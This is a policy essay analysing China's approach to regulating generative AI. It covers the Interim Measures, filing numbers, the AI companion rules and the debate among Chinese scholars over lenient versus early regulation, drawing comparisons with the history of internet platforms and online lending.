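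The rules therefore apply only to systems offered to the public. A modest chatbot on a public website has to go through the procedure, while a much more capable model used only inside a company does not. This makes sense if the main worry is what people read, but it is poorly suited to dangers that don't depend on an audience, such as an AI system damaging the computers it has access to.

### Early rules, but for which harms?

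Binding rules for generative AI came eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, whereas Alipay had operated for about seven years before the central bank's licensing took effect.

The actual gap between the technology and the rules was even shorter. Since March 2022, China had required providers of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion to file them and undergo a security assessment. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video, followed in January 2023. According to Han Kun, these rules already covered text generation and required filing. The Interim Measures had been in force for sixteen days when Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023. By contrast, payments and peer-to-peer lending had reached a mass public before their main rules arrived.

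Online video is a fairer comparison for the Interim Measures than payment licensing, because the Measures mostly control content, while payment licensing is economic regulation. China required licences for online video as early as 2007, so the speed of the AI rules looks like a continuation of its earlier approach to content. That speed is weak evidence that China has given up "develop first, regulate later" for the economic side of a new industry.

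The economic provisions are thin. Article 4 forbids companies from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms "for monopolies or to carry out unfair competition", and the word "monopolies" was added in July. The 2022 algorithm rules ban unreasonable price discrimination based on a customer's habits. The Interim Measures do not cover mergers between model developers, exclusive deals or minimum capital. General competition law does apply, and SAMR has started to use it. In February 2026 the agency published five cases of unfair competition involving AI, listed in a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than antitrust agencies did about internet companies in the twelve years before the crackdown, but five cases do not amount to a policy on market concentration.

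The rules focus more on harms to individual users. The Interim Measures cover discrimination, personal data, intellectual property and false information, and require providers to prevent minors from becoming addicted to their services. They do not address job losses or limit what a model may be able to do.

Regulators have since added detail. The deep synthesis rules already required labels, but measures in force since September 2025 specify two kinds, a visible notice and metadata embedded in the file. The 2023 rules addressed people's dependence on chatbots in only half a sentence of Article 10. In April 2026, the CAC and four other bodies issued rules, effective that July, for services that imitate a person, such as AI companions. These services must manage security from deployment to shutdown and may not give users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet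 Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

This sequence is close to "develop while regulating". The state wrote basic rules early, watched the products spread and returned to particular problems within two or three years.

### What the filing numbers show

The number of filed services has risen every year. The 2023 and 2024 figures in the table are from Sheehan and Singer, and the 2025 figure is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total for October 2026 is from a CAC notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

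| Period | Services filed | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

By the end of October 2026, another 955 applications that call someone else's filed model had been registered locally. The procedure has not stopped companies from launching products, but it is harder to tell how much it slows them. The CAC's notice counts completed filings and leaves out refusals, withdrawals and waiting times, so it would not show small developers who gave up.

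The filing system also misses some AI products. According to Merits & Tree's July 2026 bulletin, the first phase of a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Three months later, there were only 2,200 filed services and registered applications in total. Unless officials counted the same products repeatedly, most of these products had never been filed or registered.

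Unlike the early regulators of peer-to-peer lending, the CAC pursues services outside its register. However, it does so through a campaign, the style of enforcement that "normalised" supervision was supposed to replace. Companies that have filed face fairly predictable duties, but a service that has not been filed may run undisturbed for months and then be shut down suddenly.

### No national AI Law yet

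All these rules are departmental regulations, which rank below statutes, and China still has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reported. An NDRC spokesman had promised much the same at the end of July, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

Neither official gave a date. The legislature was more cautious in March. According to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026), chairman Zhao Leji promised to step up *research* on AI legislation, while planning to formulate several other laws outright. Cities and provinces are meanwhile writing their own statutes, which 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes as scouting the way for later safety rules. A comprehensive law is now an official aim, but the planning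 agency's enthusiasm for one does not mean that a bill is before the legislature.

### Lessons from history or swings in confidence

It is tempting to conclude that China regulated generative AI early because it had learned from peer-to-peer lending and Ant. Sheehan and Singer offer a different explanation. In their account, leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when they feel behind and need growth. They divide AI policy since 2017 into four eras:

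- From 2017 to early 2020, China saw itself as catching up, invested heavily and regulated little.
- From 2020 to late 2022, Chinese companies led in facial recognition and the economy rebounded, growing by 8.4 percent in 2021. Leaders felt able to afford the crackdown and the first algorithm rules.
- From late 2022 to early 2025, ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as growth dropped to about 3 percent and youth unemployment climbed above 20 percent. Regulators relaxed.
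- Since early 2025, the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has restored confidence while the economy has stayed weak, which leaves the direction of policy open.

The softening of the April 2023 draft is their best evidence. Scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, Baidu lobbied quietly, and many of the suggestions reached the final text. On 28 April, seventeen days after the draft appeared, a Politburo meeting under Xi also called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence and for an "innovation ecosystem", as well as for guarding against risks. When officials explained the Interim Measures, they put this instruction first, ahead of the harms that generative AI had already caused and the need to carry out existing laws. They did not mention peer-to-peer lending or the platforms, though governments seldom cite their own failures as a reason for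 new rules.

Yet the theory does not easily explain the draft itself. When the CAC proposed its harshest text, ChatGPT had been out for four months and the economy was already weak. Sheehan and Singer attribute this to a regulator following its usual habits, which is plausible, but it means that agencies can move against the cycle at least for a while. The first era also fits the theory poorly. They call 2025 the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and growth pointed in different directions, but by their own description China in 2017 felt behind while growing at a steady 6.5 percent. Perhaps confidence matters more than growth, in which case one would expect the tighter rules of 2025 and 2026.

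Even the labelling measures fit this account less closely than they seem to. They became final in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek-R1 was released, but the CAC had published its draft in September 2024, when by this account China was still catching up.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University lend some support to the rival view. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they trace China's AI "toolkit" to its experience of regulating social media, games and e-commerce. Sheehan and Singer partly agree, since they think the 2022 rules taught the CAC what information to ask companies for. But this experience would explain the timing only if it taught regulators that delay is dangerous, and not just how to run a register.

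The two explanations predict different responses if Chinese models fall clearly behind again during a slump. Under Sheehan and Singer's theory, regulators would relax the filing and companion rules. If officials instead learned a lesson from the peer-to-peer losses, they would keep those rules, at least where users could lose money or come to harm. A boom would also test the theory, which predicts stricter regulation then even without a new scandal.

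Which agencies act is also evidence of whether leaders learned from Ant, Alibaba and the lenders. If they did, SAMR and the financial regulators should be writing rules for AI before a few companies dominate the industry, but so far the CAC has written most of them. The AI Law could provide more evidence, because drafters normally submit a bill to the legislature with an explanation of why it is needed and which agencies will enforce it.

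## What scholars and analysts infer for AI from the internet's history

Chinese scholars who want light or gradual rules for AI generally do not call their position "develop first, regulate later". The slogan is awkward to recommend because it conflicts with the official formula of "inclusive and prudent regulation". Still, supporters of either leniency or early rules can cite the history of internet platforms, and several scholars draw lessons from it without using the phrase.

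### The case for leniency

The historical argument for regulating AI lightly holds only if early tolerance caused the platforms' success, AI resembles the platforms in the ways that mattered, and regulators can correct the harms later.

An April 2023 analysis in The Diplomat noted that people often credit China's internet success to regulators' early tolerance of experiments, and suggested that Beijing might have to accept some politically sensitive chatbot answers. Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives an example of this tolerance. Chinese law barred foreign investment in the internet sector, but officials neither approved nor banned the variable interest entities that companies used to get around this restriction. The commerce ministry proposed stricter controls in 2015, but the Foreign Investment Law of 2019 left them out.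 Many investors read this as permission, and foreign capital kept the industry growing.

Lenient regulation cannot have been enough by itself to make China's internet platforms succeed, since peer-to-peer lenders were also treated leniently and collapsed. The successful platforms also had a huge home market, from which the state had shut out some foreign rivals. Leniency probably helped them, but nobody can measure how much without knowing how they would have done under stricter rules.

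Whether AI resembles the platforms depends partly on what kind of thing AI is. Zhou Hanhua, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), argues in *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) that Chinese law treats AI in two incompatible ways, as a technology and industry to develop and as content to manage. Marxist theory distinguishes a society's productive forces, which include its tools, skills and technology, from its superstructure of politics, law and culture. Zhou thinks that managing AI as content misclassifies a new productive force as superstructure, so the rules fit it badly. He wants lawmakers to repeal whatever obstructs AI's development as well as write new rules, and to move in small, quick steps because a uniform law could do damage that is hard to reverse.

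Zhou's objection is persuasive where content rules apply to systems that publish nothing, but the Interim Measures already exempt companies' internal use, which removes much of the problem. Classifying AI as a productive technology also does not by itself imply lenient regulation, since aircraft and medicines are productive technologies too, and governments inspect them before anyone may sell them.

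Supporters of leniency can also quote an official line, "不发展是最大的不安全", or "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, uses it in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024), a symposium on the AI Law. She takes it from a report of Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business representatives in June 2023, so it was probably not coined with AI legislation in mind. In the same symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes China as near the front but still catching up, and warns that uniform rules could slow it further. The official line treats development as part of security, but it can't be used to identify which rules hold development back.

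Clear legal limits may protect the AI industry. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) argue in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* that the law should define a minimum standard of safety, partly to prevent "over-securitisation" (泛安全化), in which officials treat too many questions as security matters.

The hope that regulators can correct harms later has some support from an AI case that the economist Jiang Xiaojuan describes in *分布式AI治理* (2025). Early in 2025 Tencent introduced a user agreement for its chatbot Yuanbao that gave the company permanent, irrevocable and free use of whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, and Tencent revised the agreement three times between 1 and 5 March. It eventually apologised, acknowledged users' rights and switched off the use of their data by default, without any statement from the government.

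This was an easy case, though, because anyone could read the agreement and users could leave before they lost much. Jiang wants the state to punish malicious uses severely and set stricter preventive controls in fields such as finance and the military, rather than rely on such pressure for serious harms.

Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University argues against heavy regulation without relying on internet history. In *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), he says that "risk anxiety" should not dominate legislation. He argues that people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together, although all of them together are less likely than any one alone. That is correct, but a legislature also has to consider the chance that at least one of them happens, which is at least as high as that of the most likely one. Sun would still keep strict standards for medicine and driving.

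### The case for early rules

The opposing argument is that late correction is sudden and expensive, that large companies become hard to restrain, and that some of AI's harms will be permanent.

Ant's cancelled share sale is the obvious example of a sudden correction, but Angela Zhang sees the same pattern well outside technology. She cites Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis, the property crackdown and China's demographic crisis as examples of how a forceful but late response can make a situation very hard to reverse.

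The Collingridge dilemma gives regulators an excuse for waiting. As Jiang explains it, people could control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. The dilemma explains why regulators wait, but whether they should wait depends on how bad the harm could become in the meantime.

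The history only partly supports the claim that large companies become hard to restrain. Alibaba and Tencent did gain from years without antitrust enforcement. But regulators stopped Ant's listing ten days after Jack Ma's speech, so China's leaders had mainly lacked the will to act. Lack of will could be a bigger obstacle with AI. Angela Zhang points out that the government makes policy for AI companies while also investing in them, supplying them with data and buying their products, so she doubts that it is strongly committed to strict rules. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, who contributed to the 2024 symposium, also warn that early entrants may block later ones from the resources they need to innovate.

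The best reason to regulate early is that some harm is permanent. Later rules could not bring back the money savers lost in peer-to-peer lending. With AI, a regulator can order a company to switch off a chatbot, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, points out in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that anyone can download an open-source model, and that it is then difficult to connect later problems to its developer.

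However, early rules can go out of date. Jiang notes that the EU's AI Act took three years and four months from draft to entry into force, and that ChatGPT's arrival created new problems for its carefully designed framework.

DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts the long delay of China's own law on personal information. A team of scholars produced a draft in 2005 at a government office's request, but the project then stalled for years. When work resumed in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft survived into the law that took effect in 2021. In those sixteen years, platforms collected personal data without such a law. Supporters of waiting can argue that a 2005 law would soon have been obsolete, but the legislature could have amended it.

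### Two drafts of an AI Law

Supporters of a comprehensive AI law do not necessarily want a strict one. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan included preparing a draft AI law for the national legislature, and by May 2024 two groups of scholars had published their own drafts. CASS led the drafting of the Model AI Law 2.0, and scholars from seven universities, including Zhang Linghan's China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the other. The table follows the descriptions given in the 2024 symposium by Zhou Hui, who worked on the CASS draft, and Zhang, who worked on the universities' draft.

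| | Model AI Law 2.0 (CASS) | Scholars' draft (seven universities) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest control | Permit needed to develop or offer anything on a "negative list" | Extra duties for "key AI", such as systems in critical infrastructure and foundation models above a certain capability |
| Other AI | Filing for services with enough users; none for small services or pure research and development | Lighter duties, in categories that the regulator can revise |
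| Help for industry | Computing infrastructure, public databases, state purchasing, tax credits for spending on safety | A chapter of support for computing power, algorithms and data |
| Open source | Reduced liability under certain conditions | Exemption if free of charge |
| Liability | Relief for those who exercised due care | Possible exemption from administrative and criminal liability for those who complied |

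Both drafts would therefore bring in a law early and use it partly to promote the industry. The Model Law's strictness would depend on what officials put on the negative list. Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's forum that version 1.0 did not specify how they would draw up the list. That version also required a body made up mainly of outsiders to produce an annual "social responsibility report" on foundation models.

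The relief for open-source models is hard to reconcile with the case for early rules, because regulators can do least about these models after release. The drafters' reason, according to Han Xuzhi, another contributor to the symposium, is that providers cannot effectively control what others do with such models and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. But if providers cannot control later use, what happens before release matters more.

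Zhou Hui also wants a single AI authority, to stop several agencies from regulating the same thing. That would address a weakness in the oversight of online finance, where no regulator was clearly responsible for products such as Yu'e Bao. But in their descriptions of the drafts, neither he nor Zhang Linghan mentions mergers, exclusive deals or dominant companies, the subject of the largest antitrust case in the crackdown.

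### Small, fast and targeted rules

Several Chinese scholars prefer narrow rules now and a comprehensive law later. Zhang Linghan is one of them, although she has worked on a full draft. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), she wrote that the AI Law should draw lessons from earlier internet legislation and that lawmakers should improve the system step by step. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), she called China's approach "small, fast and targeted". Regulators acted on each new product when it began to cause visible concern, built each set of rules on the previous one, and focused more on uses than on the underlying technology.

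Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin recommend the same order in their China Daily interview. They would first remove barriers to AI development and fill gaps in the law on data, intellectual property and liability. Over three to five years, they would also move some rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking law. They reason explicitly from internet history but do not use the slogan either.

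Yao draws a similar conclusion from European history and argues for "moving fast in small steps". Yao says that other countries copied the EU's data protection law, and that their versions took effect just as Europe was starting to see the original's faults. Yao does not see regulation and development as opposites, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. China also has precedents for the gradual method. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI moved from local pilot projects to national standards.

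The main objection to narrow rules is that they do not form a system. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) finds that China's scattered AI provisions leave some activities unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang wants a dedicated law with public trust as its central purpose.

China's approach may be a third path, or it may be "develop first" for everything except content. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, treat it as a distinct model, "partner-type" regulation, which they also find in Britain. They contrast this model with the EU's "paternalistic" control and the United States' "night watchman" approach.

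Zhang Linghan's own description gives reason for doubt. She says the Interim Measures concentrate on services, particularly content security, and leave room for development at the model level. She also says Chinese regulators respond to observable risks, not hypothetical ones, so their rules are bound to come after the first harm. This can still be "develop while regulating" when a harm starts small and spreads over months, but it amounts to "develop first" when the first serious case cannot be undone.

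The 2026 rules on AI companions, however, deal with emotional dependence and protect children and elderly people. These aims have little to do with censorship, so "everything except content" is too broad. "Develop first" better describes China's approach to competition, jobs and the dangers of the models themselves, areas where Zhang Linghan, Yao, Zhi and Dai propose little.

### Angela Zhang's warning

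Angela Zhang worries more about leniency than the other scholars and analysts do. She thinks the Interim Measures and local AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and officials that Beijing wants growth. Shenzhen and Shanghai, for instance, require advance assessment of high-risk AI, but their regulations contain no guidance on how to classify it.

She expects this leniency to make regulation lag behind the technology. In her view, China's leaders would act decisively against a clear danger, because failing to do so would damage their legitimacy. But the risks of AI are uncertain, and information travels poorly to the top of the hierarchy. By the time leaders understand a harm, it may be too late to reverse. She warns more of AI accidents, and even disasters, than of another campaign against companies. But by her account in *High Wire*, a disaster is the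 kind of shock that sets off a harsh crackdown.

The best reply starts with her own summary of the paper for a University of Cologne blog, where she says the crackdown showed that harsh measures can have strong repercussions in the market. Economic weakness and American chip controls give leaders further reasons to avoid another crackdown. Regulators also know more about AI companies than their predecessors knew about online lenders, because the CAC learns from filings who offers which models to the public. They have also shown, with the labelling and companion rules, that they can tighten regulation in stages.

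This is a good reply to the fear that leaders will choose another crackdown in ordinary times. It is weaker if a disaster comes first, because leaders would then worry less about the market's reaction. The CAC's information is also incomplete. Angela Zhang cites Baidu founder Robin Li's count of 238 large language models in China by January 2024, of which only about 40 had approval. The security assessments mostly test content, so they would reveal little about a model's other dangers. The reasons for avoiding a crackdown are also reasons to put off moderate rules, which would lead to the delay Zhang fears.

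### How far AI resembles the platforms

China's internet platforms grew up in a protected home market, and Chinese chatbots have much the same protection. According to press reports that Angela Zhang cites, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant by February 2023 not to offer ChatGPT, and Apple later removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

Unlike the internet platforms, Chinese AI companies face American export controls that limit the advanced chips they can buy. Lenient rules gave the platforms room to find customers, but leniency cannot produce chips. The controls therefore reduce what leniency can achieve, even as they make it more attractive to China's leaders. Cheng Ying recommends countering American pressure with public funding, tax relief and government purchasing, all of which a state could combine with strict safety rules.

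Another difference is that Alibaba and Tencent started out under few digital laws, whereas AI developers already have to obey the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Han Xuzhi notes that these laws regulate the whole process from development to use. Holding back on AI-specific rules is therefore less risky than leaving online lenders alone was. But the same laws make it easier for regulators to act suddenly. The CAC used all three to fine Didi and could use them against an AI company without waiting for an AI Law.

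The largest difference is in the technology. Ride-hailing and payments were specific services, each with an obvious, if slow, regulator. Zhang Linghan calls generative AI systems "foundational tools rather than discrete services", whose risks can appear unpredictably in many fields. That makes it harder to decide which agency is responsible and would make a late correction more disruptive. When peer-to-peer lenders closed, they mainly hurt their own investors, but withdrawing a widely used model would disrupt every business that had built products on it.

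Competition may be the one area where AI regulators can safely wait longer. Jiang argues that people can switch from one AI model to another with a few clicks, so even the developer of the best model faces pressure from rivals. Merchants could not leave Alibaba so easily, because their customers were there. But she warns that control of data, computing power and algorithms strengthens large companies. Switching will also become harder as businesses build a particular model into their own software.
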